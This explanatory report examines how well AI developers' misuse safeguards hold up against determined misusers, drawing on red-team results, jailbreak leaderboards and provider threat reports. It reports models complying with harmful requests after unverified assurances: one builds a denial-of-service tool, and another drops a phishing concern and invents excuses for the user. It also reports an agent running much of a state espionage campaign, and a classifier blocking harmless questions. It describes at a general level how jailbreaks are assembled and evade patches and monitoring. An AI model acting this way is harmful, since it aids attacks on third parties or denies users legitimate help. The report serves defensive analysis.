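# How well voluntary AI safeguards work against people determined to get around them

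## What are the safeguards, and who tries to get past them?

AI safeguards are measures that an AI model's developer or host adds to stop, detect or punish harmful use. Most of these models are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. They can answer questions on almost any subject, and some of those answers would help a person build a weapon or break into a computer network. Developers therefore train their models to decline certain requests. They also screen traffic with separate programs and suspend, ban or report people who misuse the service. A jailbreak is a prompting technique that defeats these measures.

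Which measures are possible depends on where the model runs. People can reach a closed model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, only through a service that its developer or a partner controls. An open-weight model is one that anybody can download, run on their own machine and alter. (The weights are the numbers that training produces, and whoever has them has the model.)

Nearly all of these safeguards are voluntary, meaning the developer chooses them, sets their strength and can weaken them later. But the law requires OpenAI and other leading providers to report child sexual abuse material, and OpenAI keeps flagged images for that purpose even when it has promised a customer that it will store nothing else.

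Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, illustrates how much discretion a developer has over its safeguards. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic deliberately launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, then retrained the filter and in August cut these interventions by about 85 percent in its own testing. Another safeguard weakened the model's answers to some requests about building frontier language models, without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect roughly 0.03 percent of traffic (Fortune, 2026). Critics objected loudly, and by 11 June Anthropic had apologised and said it would make the restriction visible, according to *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026).

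### One request through a closed service

Suppose that somebody asks a closed chatbot how to make a chemical weapon.

One safeguard is in place before he types anything. Refusal training is training that makes the model itself decline harmful requests. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, imagine a developer who trains an assistant to follow a constitution, a written set of principles that forbids help with large-scale harm. Real policies draw finer lines. OpenAI wants ChatGPT to refuse tactics and planning that could enable violence, but to discuss violence for historical or educational purposes while leaving out operational detail, as OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains. The model has only the text in front of it to go on, and the same words can come from a novelist and a poisoner. What the user notices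 is a polite refusal, or an answer thinner than he hoped for. The exchange stays in the chat history like any other. On Anthropic's consumer plans a chat that the user deletes leaves the company's storage within 30 days, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*

The request also goes through a classifier, a separate model that scores text and flags or blocks what it scores as harmful. In the set-up that Clymer and colleagues describe, an input classifier checks the request and, if it is harmful, rejects it and logs the incident. If the request gets through, an output classifier checks the request and the reply together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that merges the two jobs. Its classifier scores the prompt alone, then scores the reply in small batches as the model generates it, so it can stop the reply partway through.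 Running an accurate classifier on all traffic takes a lot of compute, so a lighter one screens everything first and passes any exchange it flags as suspicious (about a tenth of all traffic, in one version) to the more accurate one. The first classifier can produce many false alarms without blocking harmless requests, because its flags only trigger a second check.

According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, the company's classifiers check the files, web results and stored memory that the model reads, as well as what the user types. Text that the user has never seen can therefore trigger a classifier.

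What a user now sees when a safeguard is triggered depends on the company. With Claude, the user usually gets an answer from a less capable model, along with a notice. Anthropic calls this a fallback. It blocks some requests outright, such as attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety checks* explains that OpenAI may hold back a reply while it runs further checks. If the check fails, the request stops before any text appears. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* says that a notice of extra checks does not by itself mean the user has broken a rule. Anthropic gives software developers who buy direct access to Claude more detail than chatbot users get. It tells them whether a classifier or the model itself refused and, if it was a classifier, which one. This helps honest developers fix their products, but presumably also helps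 dishonest ones get around the safeguards.

When Anthropic's automated systems flag a consumer chat as a violation, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven.

So far the episode has taken seconds, and no person has looked at it. The next layer, account enforcement, is slower. At OpenAI, automated systems pass flagged accounts and conversations to trained staff, who read the surrounding conversation and look for patterns of behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, send it up for closer review or find that the user has committed a bannable offence. The user learns of the review only if he is warned or banned.

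In ChatGPT, OpenAI typically warns the user or blocks the reply, and reserves bans for egregious behaviour. When it bans someone, it closes the account and any others it can tie to the same person, and tries to catch new ones. The user can appeal. Where another business has built a product on OpenAI's models, OpenAI can cut off a single end user if the business gives each one an identifier. Otherwise, it may suspend access for the whole organisation.

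As a last step, OpenAI notifies the police when conversations point to an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others. It does this after a deeper investigation, which it reserves for a limited subset of cases.

### The same request elsewhere

Most of these safeguards disappear when someone runs an open-weight model at home. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. A developer can publish filters alongside the weights, but the user can easily switch them off. Refusal training is part of the model itself, so a freshly downloaded copy may well decline a harmful request. But further training can undo this, and Casper and colleagues think developers can at best make that laborious. Thousands of "stripped models", text models altered specifically to disable safeguards, are already in circulation. The developer also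 has no account to ban, no log to review, and no way to withdraw a flawed model that people have downloaded. When OpenAI found in April 2025 that an update had made one of its closed models excessively flattering, it returned to the earlier version. It cannot do that with its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

When people rent an open-weight model from a host, a company that runs such models on its own machines and sells access, there is again a business between the user and the model. The host has customer accounts and the traffic passes through its hardware, so it could operate every layer of safeguards, from classifiers to police reports. The original developer has little say in whether the host does this, and the host could just as easily serve a model with its built-in safeguards removed.

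Services that cannot read the conversation are a more mixed case, because "cannot read" covers several arrangements. Under zero data retention, a contract in which the provider agrees not to store a customer's inputs and outputs, classifiers can still check each request as it passes, but the provider loses staff review and the ability to detect patterns across requests. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that existing checks of this kind evaluate each interaction individually, while some serious risks show only across several. Anthropic had the same concern when it began in June 2026 to require 30 days of storage for its strongest models, even for business customers that previously had zero retention. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives espionage and data extortion campaigns as examples of misuse that surfaces only across many requests.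 Anthropic has since eased the rule. According to its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, eligible customers get zero retention on Fable until a system that keeps the logs in the customer's own cloud is ready. Private inference goes further than zero data retention, since the operator cannot read the text even while the model is processing it.

| Layer | Closed service | Open-weight model at home | Open-weight model from a host | Private inference |
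|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Yes | Until someone removes it | Unless the host serves a stripped model | Yes, if the model still has it |
| Classifiers | Yes | Only if the user leaves them on | If the host runs them | Only if built into the sealed system |
| Staff review of chats | Yes | No | If the host keeps logs and reads them | No |
| Bans | Yes | No | If the host enforces its rules | Possible, with little evidence to go on |
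| Police reports | In rare cases | No | If the host makes them | Hardly, for want of evidence |

### Four kinds of user

The people who trigger these safeguards vary at least as much as the services do. Some are curious about what the chatbot will say, or have an innocent question that sounds bad. Others are opportunists, who have a harmful aim but little commitment to it, and stop at the first refusal.

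Determined misusers respond to a safeguard that blocks them by spending more time, money or skill on the same aim. They include persistent novices and skilled or state-backed groups. Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend, in effect a "lone wolf", and they count something as a misuse attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. Anthropic warns that skilled or state-backed groups know how to make a dangerous task look like ordinary research, and it cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain active chemical and biological weapons programmes.

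A single success rate cannot show how well a safeguard works against each of these groups. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people who send a forbidden request, 800 are curious, 180 are opportunists, 19 are persistent novices and one works for a state. A safeguard that turns away everyone in the first two groups and nobody in the others has a success rate of 98 percent overall, but zero against determined misusers.

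Counting requests instead of people also hides the effect of persistence. Suppose that a classifier stops 99 attempts in 100. A curious user who tries once has a 1 percent chance of getting through, while somebody who tries 300 times has a chance of about 95 percent if the attempts are independent. The classifier is the same in both cases, so the gap comes entirely from the user's persistence. Real attempts are not independent, however, and a ban may well end the series early. The results of a red team (testers whom the developer pays or invites to defeat its safeguards) mislead in the other direction, because they are a poor guide to how the safeguards work against someone who gives up after one try. Clymer and colleagues would replace the single rate with a curve that relates the time a person spends on evasion to the number of harmful requests they get answered.

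Safeguards can vary by user. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), its Astra model refuses a broader range of requests about hacking from accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk. Anthropic loosens its safeguards for security and life-science organisations that pass its verification programmes.

### Prevention, delay and detection

A safeguard can prevent a harmful act, delay it, or reveal the person behind it. It prevents the act if the user never gets the AI's help and either gives up or fails without it. Prevention is easiest against opportunists.

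Safeguards delay misusers through the evasion cost, which is the time, money and risk it takes to get a harmful request answered despite them. Clymer and colleagues base their whole argument on it. If getting round the safeguards takes longer than the model's help would save, the model is no use to the misuser, even though he could in principle defeat them. His time for the project is also limited, and each ban uses up some of it. Meanwhile, the developer can fix the vulnerability he is looking for. In their hypothetical example, the developer updates its models every 24 hours and buys jailbreaks on the black market when they become cheap enough for a novice. Some real measures work the same way on a very small scale. For example, Anthropic charges for certain requests that it blocks before any answer appears, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. A few weeks' delay could end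 a novice's project but would barely affect a state weapons programme.

Detecting misuse helps only if someone acts on it. The Standard reported that eight people died and 27 were injured in the attack at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School in British Columbia. OpenAI later disclosed that it had known of the attacker's account. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, described the events in a letter to a Canadian minister. An automated system detected the account in June 2025, and OpenAI banned it after staff reviewed it. The company did not tell the police because reviewers saw no "credible and imminent planning". It discovered the attacker's second account only after the attacker's name became public. O'Leary wrote that the company would now refer the case to the police under its revised criteria.

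Detection worked, at least the first time, but the attack still happened. The case supports few conclusions beyond that, because the letter does not say that ChatGPT helped with the attack, and nobody can know whether calling the police eight months earlier would have changed anything.

### The futility objection

The obvious objection to these safeguards is that anyone dangerous enough to matter will get around them, so they burden only harmless people.

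Anthropic says that sophisticated actors know how to hide their intent, and that it launched Fable 5 expecting its classifier to wrongly block many harmless requests. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking "What is protein?" got the writer downgraded to a weaker model.

But the objection depends on dangerous people being skilled, and often they aren't. The Tumbler Ridge attacker had an ordinary account that an automated system detected, and a few weeks of obstruction or a call to the police might make a large difference with people like that. The objection also depends on delay and detection being worthless, which is plausible for a state laboratory but much less so for a novice working alone.

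A novice needs neither skill nor patience if he can download an equally capable model with its safeguards removed. He can skip the closed service altogether, so it hardly matters how hard that service's safeguards are to evade.

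## How much effort does it take to defeat the safeguards of closed models?

The effort needed to defeat a closed model's safeguards depends mostly on which company runs the model and what the person asks for. In recent tests, the quickest successful attack took ten minutes and the cheapest cost an estimated $24. But two models tested in July 2026 withstood all 1,500 attacks that one group of testers tried on them.

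Testers mostly look for a universal jailbreak, one reusable method that defeats a model's safeguards across many kinds of harmful request. A single forbidden answer is rarely much use to an attacker. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company worries less about one reply that slips past one layer of safeguards because it assumes that somebody trying to make a biological weapon would need repeated, tailored help with many steps. With a universal jailbreak, that person could keep getting such help until the company noticed.

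### Ten minutes and seven hours

The British government's AI Security Institute reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that its red team has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has examined, and that the answers it extracts are nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. In February 2026 the institute announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

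The Institute's best-known figure is older, from December 2025, and compares two leading models released six months apart. The Institute timed how long an expert red-teamer needed to find a universal jailbreak in each model for biological misuse, one of the fields that developers defend most heavily. The first model took 10 minutes and the second more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long. Once jailbroken, the first model complied with 98 percent of the forbidden requests and the second with 89 percent.

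A government press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, called this "a roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations. That is a generous reading of two attacks on two unnamed models. The release also doesn't mention that the testers used an already public weakness in the first attack but had to invent a new and complex attack for the second. Some of the 40-fold gap therefore reflects the extra work of finding a new attack rather than applying a known one. The second developer still deserves credit for closing the easy routes.

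The AI Security Institute found much less progress elsewhere. Finding a biological jailbreak took 30 minutes for one recent model and about ten times as long for a recent model from another company. In another comparison, it took five hours to find a biological jailbreak for a single model, but only ten minutes to find one for a different kind of harm. An open-weight model took 20 minutes to jailbreak.

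The Institute attributes the differences between companies mainly to effort and money. Some companies spend far more than others on building and testing their defences, and a company may not give its best defences to every model it sells. The differences between kinds of harm have more technical causes. Developers may design a classifier to cover only one field, and a field is easier to block when few people ask similar questions for harmless reasons.

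More intelligent models are not reliably harder to fool. The Institute compared models' scores on a hard science test with how well they resisted attacks in a public competition, and ability accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in resistance. A more capable model can even be easier to attack if the classifier monitoring it is too weak to interpret the conversation.

### The same attacks on four companies' models

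The Institute doesn't name the models in these comparisons, so its figures don't show which company does well. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, has published a comparison that names the models. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) ran the same attacks on the flagship models of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok.

FAR.AI broke known jailbreaks, most of them public, into 67 components and combined these into 1,500 attacks, 1,000 at random and 500 on the advice of one experienced red-teamer. The test set had 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so FAR.AI first tried each attack on eight requests per field. It tried those that worked on at least half of them on 24 more, and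 those that passed this second round on all 72. FAR.AI called an attack universal if it succeeded on at least 75 percent of the requests in one field, which is narrower than the usual meaning.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
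| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

More than three quarters of the expert's attacks worked on Grok 4.5 in at least one field. In the cyber field alone, the cost of finding a Grok jailbreak by random search fell to $24, according to FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Expertise raised the yield about tenfold but didn't uncover different weaknesses. The expert did best in the same combinations of model and field where random search already did well.

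Newer models were not always safer. The expert found ten universal jailbreaks for biology that worked on Grok 4.3 and none that worked on its successor, Grok 4.5. In the other four fields, Grok 4.5 was at least as easy to break as Grok 4.3. The expert also found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's and OpenAI's previous flagships, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

The dollar figures are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, so they are better for ranking the models than for predicting what anyone would pay. The $14,000 is a lower bound that depends partly on how long FAR.AI searched. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, by the usual statistical rule of thumb. A longer search would have raised the lower bound if it still found no successful attack, or replaced it with an estimate if it found one.

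The counts of successful jailbreaks are probably too low. FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 responses by hand to check its automated graders, and found that the graders wrongly counted 2.3 percent of failed attacks as successes but missed 23.6 percent of real successes. However, the labellers were not chemists or biologists, and Timm and colleagues did not directly test whether the answers were accurate. They cite earlier work in which jailbreaking made a model's answers worse, and newer research suggesting that this effect disappears as models become more capable.

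Rohin Shah, a safety director at Google DeepMind, objected that the results do not comprehensively assess Gemini, because jailbreaks vary in severity. That is true, but all four models faced the same requests, so differences in severity can hardly explain why the expert found 231 universal jailbreaks for Gemini and none for Claude.

A more serious limit is that FAR.AI left out every method that adapts to the target's responses, so the zeros in the table for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol mean only that a cheap, mechanical search failed. Adaptive methods cost much more to run and tend to do best against models that resist simpler attacks. The automated method that the AI Security Institute announced in February is a reason to take this limit seriously, although it predates both models and may not work on them unchanged.

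### How the stronger defences work

Timm and colleagues credit the better results to more than a year of work on layered defences. Anthropic began using its constitutional classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI introduced comparable layers that July.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) described the original constitutional classifiers. The constitution is a written list of the kinds of content that Anthropic permits and forbids in a field such as chemical weapons. A language model uses the list to write large numbers of sample requests and answers, both permitted and forbidden, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on them. Anthropic varies the language and style of the samples so that the classifiers will recognise a forbidden request in disguise. When a new threat appears, Anthropic can amend the list, generate new samples and retrain the classifiers without waiting for real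 misuse. The original system used separate classifiers for requests and replies.

Anthropic offered outsiders money to defeat an early version of its safeguards against jailbreaks. To win up to $15,000, a participant had to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours trying, and nobody succeeded. However, that version refused too many harmless requests to be practical. In February 2025, Anthropic put a revised version online for a week and invited the public to get through eight levels of questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours in total, and four of them passed all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak.

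The totals are much larger than the Institute's seven hours, but they include the time of everyone who tried, even the many who failed. The public round's 3,700 hours average about 11 per participant, and the person who found the universal jailbreak spent only part of that total.

In April 2026 OpenAI also announced a $25,000 bounty for the first universal jailbreak to get GPT-5.5 to answer five biological safety questions from a fresh chat without triggering its moderation, according to Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026). A prize of this size at least gives an honest finder a reason to report a jailbreak, though someone who wants a biological weapon may care less about the money.

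In the 2026 successor to the constitutional classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues combined the input and output classifiers. The old output classifier judged each reply without seeing the request, so it could miss harmful replies that look innocent on their own. Anthropic also added probes, very small classifiers that read the model's internal activity while it is working. Probes add little computation because they mostly reuse what the model has already computed. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in about 1,700 hours of red-teaming and 198,000 queries.

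OpenAI's current system works similarly. A fast classifier picks out messages about biology, chemistry or hacking, and a slower model trained to reason about safety then decides whether to block the response. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI also monitors the model's internal activity for signs that harmful content is coming, which can trigger a pause for further checks.

### OpenAI's tests of its own models

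OpenAI tests its models with these outer layers switched off, so its figures can be used to estimate roughly how much of the protection comes from the layers and how much from the model's own refusals.

In one test, attacker models wrote a fixed set of jailbreak prompts designed to defeat earlier GPT models. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8 percent of the prompts on high-risk biology and 59 percent of those on hacking. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026 after further training against such attacks, refused 97.3 percent of the biology prompts and 91.5 percent of the hacking prompts. OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker model that it had kept out of the training, to check that Astra could also resist attackers it had not trained against.

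GPT-5.6 Sol's 5.8 percent is surprising because it is one of the two models for which FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak. OpenAI deliberately chose hard prompts, which make the older model look weaker than it would in ordinary use. But FAR.AI attacked the service that paying customers use, where the classifiers are running. The comparison is indirect because the two sets of attacks were different, but it suggests that much of the model's resistance to FAR.AI's attacks came from the classifiers.

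Which of a company's models a person uses also matters. GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest of the GPT-6 family, refused 73.8 percent of the same high-risk biology prompts, well below Astra's rate. Buyers may learn little about the rest of a company's range from its flagship's score.

OpenAI then attacked Astra with its safeguards in place. One part of the automated search for jailbreaks used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on a standard AI chip, counting only the computing for the model under attack. The searchers had an advantage over outsiders because they could read Astra's private reasoning and the safeguards' internal policies. They found additional jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop software exploits, and OpenAI added mitigations. Previously reported jailbreaks no longer produced a qualifying exploit.

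Four private red-teaming firms also tried to jailbreak the model. They could see which layer had blocked each attempt, which an ordinary user cannot always do. To count, a jailbreak had to get the model to do things that OpenAI's policies forbid while leaving it competent enough to do them. None of the firms found one. This is encouraging, though OpenAI chose the firms and set the criteria. OpenAI says that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind, and that it aims to make them take considerable time and effort to find.

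### Asking without a jailbreak

Some people get a harmful answer just by asking. The AI Security Institute has seen models answer some malicious requests directly, even in fields where their safeguards are otherwise good. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, gave a set of biology requests to a version of Astra with safeguards on. OpenAI reports that the model refused 82.9 percent of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Not all of the remaining 17 percent are dangerous, since SecureBio noted when it tested the earlier model that the answers that get through vary a good deal in risk.

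In July 2026 Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorists' use of technology, reported results from a pilot of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark. The organisation asked 27 models for help with terrorist activity and graded nearly 2,500 answers. The models refused fully in 57 percent of cases. In another 15 percent they began with a warning but then supplied the content, so anyone who read only the opening lines would mistake these answers for refusals. In the organisation's judgement, about a third of all the answers gave real help towards making a weapon or planning an attack, beyond what an ordinary search would return.

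Only four of the 27 models were closed, so the averages are weak evidence about closed services. One of the four, Claude, was among the safest, along with Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi. Two of the other 23 were stripped models, which complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests. Leaving them out would raise the refusal rate only from 57 to about 61 percent, if every model received about the same number of prompts.

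Tech Against Terrorism drew up the categories, ran the test and graded the answers itself, and another grader might well judge differently what counts as real help. The pilot also covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse on the organisation's list. Its results may not hold for the rest, because the models' behaviour varied so much by subject. They refused about 80 percent of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two thirds of those about operational security and planning.

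Every prompt in the pilot was a single question. The testers sent no follow-ups, did not retry after a refusal and used no jailbreaks. A determined misuser would do all three, so the results can be read as a lower bound on what such a person could get from the models. Even within the pilot, compliance with the same technical request ranged from 17 to 42 percent depending on the purpose the user stated.

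### What expert hours say about a novice

The AI Security Institute expects that a novice would take far longer than seven hours to develop an attack like the one its expert found, which is surely right for discovering one. The Institute also cautions that a model's compliance may be a poor guide to risk, because it doesn't show whether the answers are accurate or whether a novice could use them. A biologist may notice a wrong answer, but a novice has no way to tell and might spend weeks on it.

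But a novice doesn't have to discover a method if somebody else has published one that works. The Institute's expert needed only ten minutes when there was a known weakness to use, and a novice who found the same information might not have needed much longer. FAR.AI says a person could find the building blocks of some of its successful jailbreaks in about 15 minutes of searching. Its random search combined components without regard to which ones work well and still broke Grok 4.5 for $58, which suggests that an attacker may not need to know how to choose them. Building the toolkit took skill, but using it would take much less, so one competent person who circulated something similar could make evasion much easier for everybody else.

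Developers of closed models can patch jailbreaks by changing the classifier or the model for every user at once, and they can find published jailbreaks as easily as anyone else. OpenAI has a team on call around the clock to investigate new jailbreaks, and it retests each model against earlier ones. It is also working with other companies on a common scale for rating their severity. The AI Security Institute reports that its biosecurity red-teaming with OpenAI and Anthropic uncovered dozens of vulnerabilities, including new routes to universal jailbreaks, and that it helped fix critical ones.

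Patches seem to block exact copies of a jailbreak better than new versions of the same idea. Timm and colleagues rewrote most of the public methods they used because they expected companies to have already blocked the widely circulated wording, and the underlying mechanism often still worked in its new form. Patches probably hurt novices most, because people who copied a jailbreak without understanding why it worked have to find another one instead of rebuilding it. Someone who finds a jailbreak and keeps it private can expect it to last longer, but then only they and the people they trust benefit from it.

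The time an expert needs to defeat a model's safeguards is a reasonable basis for comparing two models, but it doesn't reliably predict how long a novice will take. That depends more on how many effective methods are in circulation and how long each one keeps working, and few published tests measure either.

The tests also don't measure the risk of losing an account. FAR.AI sent several hundred thousand prompts in its tests, and OpenAI's outside testers used a special interface that the company had set up for them. A novice who sent even a small fraction of that number from an ordinary account would be asking about weapons repeatedly where the provider's monitoring systems could detect it. He might lose the account before or shortly after he found a method that worked, and then have to start again under another name.

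## What do monitoring and account bans catch in practice?

Providers of closed models catch many kinds of misuse, from romance scams to state-backed espionage. But in several of the best-documented cases, they acted only after the model had provided much of the help the user wanted. Nobody knows what share of misusers they catch, and a ban doesn't reliably keep a dangerous person off the service.

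### What OpenAI and Anthropic have caught

The largest published count concerns child sexual abuse. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children between January and June 2026, or about 700 a day. The page has no comparable totals for scams, hacking or planned violence.

For other kinds of misuse, OpenAI mostly publishes case studies. It says it has disrupted more than 40 networks since early 2024. According to Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026), the accounts OpenAI reported banning in February belonged to romance scammers, people posing as law firms or US officials, and influence operations, including a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister.

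OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two more networks. Both probably originated in China, where OpenAI doesn't allow access to its models, and the operators got access through VPNs, which hide a user's location. One group posed as Americans and wrote posts blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. The other produced cartoons and short comments attacking American tariffs. ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on a Chinese dissident for the first group but did write the data-centre posts, each of which could pass for an ordinary political opinion.

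OpenAI found material from both groups on X, so the operators had used ChatGPT's help before they lost their accounts. Most of the posts got little or no response. OpenAI rated the activity Category One on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an influence campaign spreads, because it stayed on one platform and didn't catch on. The low rating reflects a weak campaign more than a timely ban, since the posts were already public before the ban.

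Anthropic has published figures on a much larger group, 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026 (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*). It found the accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigations. Guru and colleagues summarised what each account had done and matched the summaries to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking techniques that the research organisation MITRE maintains.

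Most of the accounts used Claude to prepare for attacks. Of the 832, 560 (67 percent) used it to write malware, while only 54 (6.5 percent) used it for lateral movement, which means moving from one machine to others inside a network that the attacker has already broken into. These figures cover only what people did with Claude, so they don't show that Anthropic stopped most of them at an early stage. Someone who had Claude write malware could have copied the code and carried out the attack without Claude, even after being banned.

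Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score out of 100, which combines the actor's intent and skill, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential impact. In the first half of the year, 33 percent of the accounts rated medium risk or higher, compared with 56 percent in the second half. They think attackers are using AI more for work inside live networks, but they acknowledge that part of the rise may come from Anthropic getting better at detecting serious operations. The sample is also not random, because Anthropic chose the banned accounts it knew enough about to classify, and these may well be the busier ones.

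The maximum score of 100 went to a state-sponsored espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. The attackers set up Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to run hacking tools and decide by itself what to try next. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) says that Claude Code needed human input only at a few key moments.

According to Guru and colleagues, this operation compromised government and critical-infrastructure targets in several countries. Claude stole credentials, used them to move through one victim's cloud systems, and prepared tens of thousands of internal records for removal. A person then directed the final download. Anthropic therefore acted after the theft for at least one victim.

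The campaign was also hard to pick out by the usual signs. It used 30 ATT&CK techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts and fewer than several low-risk ones, so ranking accounts by the number of techniques they used would not have put it at the top. It stood out because the attackers chained the steps together with little human involvement. Anthropic says it is developing ways to detect that pattern.

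Catching someone late can still help protect later victims. Anthropic has extended its classifiers and probes to cover behaviour typical of the highest-risk accounts, and its most capable models now have safeguards that block some requests, such as those for ransomware development, as they arrive.

### Logs from the criminals' own machines

Providers can report only the misuse they notice. In August 2026 Talos, the threat-research group of the networking company Cisco, published a study without this limitation. Programming assistants such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex log the user's prompts on the machine where they run, and Talos has collected many such logs from people it considers malicious. It attributes its access to these users' mistakes, but doesn't say exactly how it got the logs or how many it has. The collection can include sessions that never set off an alarm at the provider.

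Talos concluded that safeguards gave little protection. Most of the time the model complied after a short assurance that took seconds to type and that nobody verified. Talos found no sophisticated trickery, and the problem was not specific to one model or platform. Refusals also achieved little, and one actor who ran into them switched to an uncensored model.

In one case the model objected only after it had built the tool. A user with little understanding of programming wanted software for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or network with traffic until it stops working. He gave an innocent explanation, and after some questions about the target, the model wrote the software. He returned repeatedly for repairs and changes. Later parts of the conversation suggested that he controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions, presumably other people's. The model then began to object and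 kept objecting through many further attempts, but he already had a basic version.

Those late objections still hindered him, because he couldn't fix the faults himself and had to argue with the model over every repair. Talos thinks he could start making money from the attacks, but only if he can get the model to comply.

In another case, a user wanted to send email to tens of millions of addresses, and the model at first described the plan as "phishing-adjacent". It reversed that judgement after he made one unverified claim about where the addresses had come from. The model accepted the claim and added its own innocent explanation for the suspicious evidence.

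The individual cases in the study are less one-sided than its conclusion. Models refused to run an exploit against a live website and to write a page for stealing login details. They also often asked apparent beginners to prove they had permission to test a company's systems. But the refusals were inconsistent. The operator who was refused the exploit and the login page got help with password attacks in other conversations, and someone willing to keep asking needs only some requests to succeed.

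### Skill still matters

Talos found that what users achieved with AI depended largely on their existing skill. Beginners could put together programs that technically worked but could do little to improve them.

The bulk emailer knew his trade well but was a weak programmer. The model built him a large, complicated mailing platform, but his messages failed authentication throughout the period the logs cover, and Gmail eventually began to limit his mail. A fairly junior security tester had a model try about 1.9 million passwords against a website, but no login succeeded. At the other extreme, one set of operators built a toolkit that could run an attack from reconnaissance to a lasting foothold without a human operator. They broke into a series of targets, mainly in Southeast Asia, and Talos found little or no sign that a model had objected.

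Anthropic's figures seem to contradict this. Guru and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.28 between an account's technical skill and the rest of its risk score, so skill explains about 8 percent of the variation in that score. Anthropic reports that the least skilled accounts used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

The two findings are probably compatible, because Anthropic and Talos measured different things. Anthropic's count of techniques doesn't show how many of them worked, and its risk score includes potential harm as well as actual harm. Talos looked at what people achieved. With AI, a beginner may well be able to attempt nearly everything an expert attempts but still fail more often. Anthropic's measure of skill is also somewhat uncertain, since Claude graded it from each user's prompts and tools.

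If Talos's cases are typical, safeguards mainly obstruct the people who need the most help from the model. A beginner has to go back to the model for every fix and risks a refusal each time, while an expert who knows what he wants gives it fewer reasons to refuse.

### Why nobody can calculate a detection rate

A detection rate depends on how many misusers the provider missed as well as how many it caught. Anthropic's 832 accounts would be 83 percent of the total if its service had 1,000 malicious accounts, and less than 1 percent if it had 100,000. The number caught is also incomplete, because Anthropic banned more accounts than it analysed. OpenAI's count of 40 networks has the same gap.

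Talos's logs probably include misuse that providers missed, but they can't be used to measure how much, because a prompt log on someone's laptop doesn't show whether the provider had flagged the account or later banned it.

The logs also come from people careless enough to leave them where researchers could find them, so they largely leave out more careful criminals, who are presumably also harder for providers to catch. People who gave up at the first refusal are probably missing too, because they would have no criminal operation for Talos to find. Leaving out the careful criminals makes safeguards look better than they are, while leaving out those who gave up makes them look worse, and it is not known which effect is larger.

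Talos could share the accounts in its logs with the providers, and the providers could disclose how many they had already banned. That would give a detection rate, though only for careless criminals.

### After the flag: Tumbler Ridge

A provider that finds a dangerous user still has to decide whether to warn them, ban them or tell the police. In June 2025, OpenAI banned the account of the person who later carried out the Tumbler Ridge attack, but did not tell the police.

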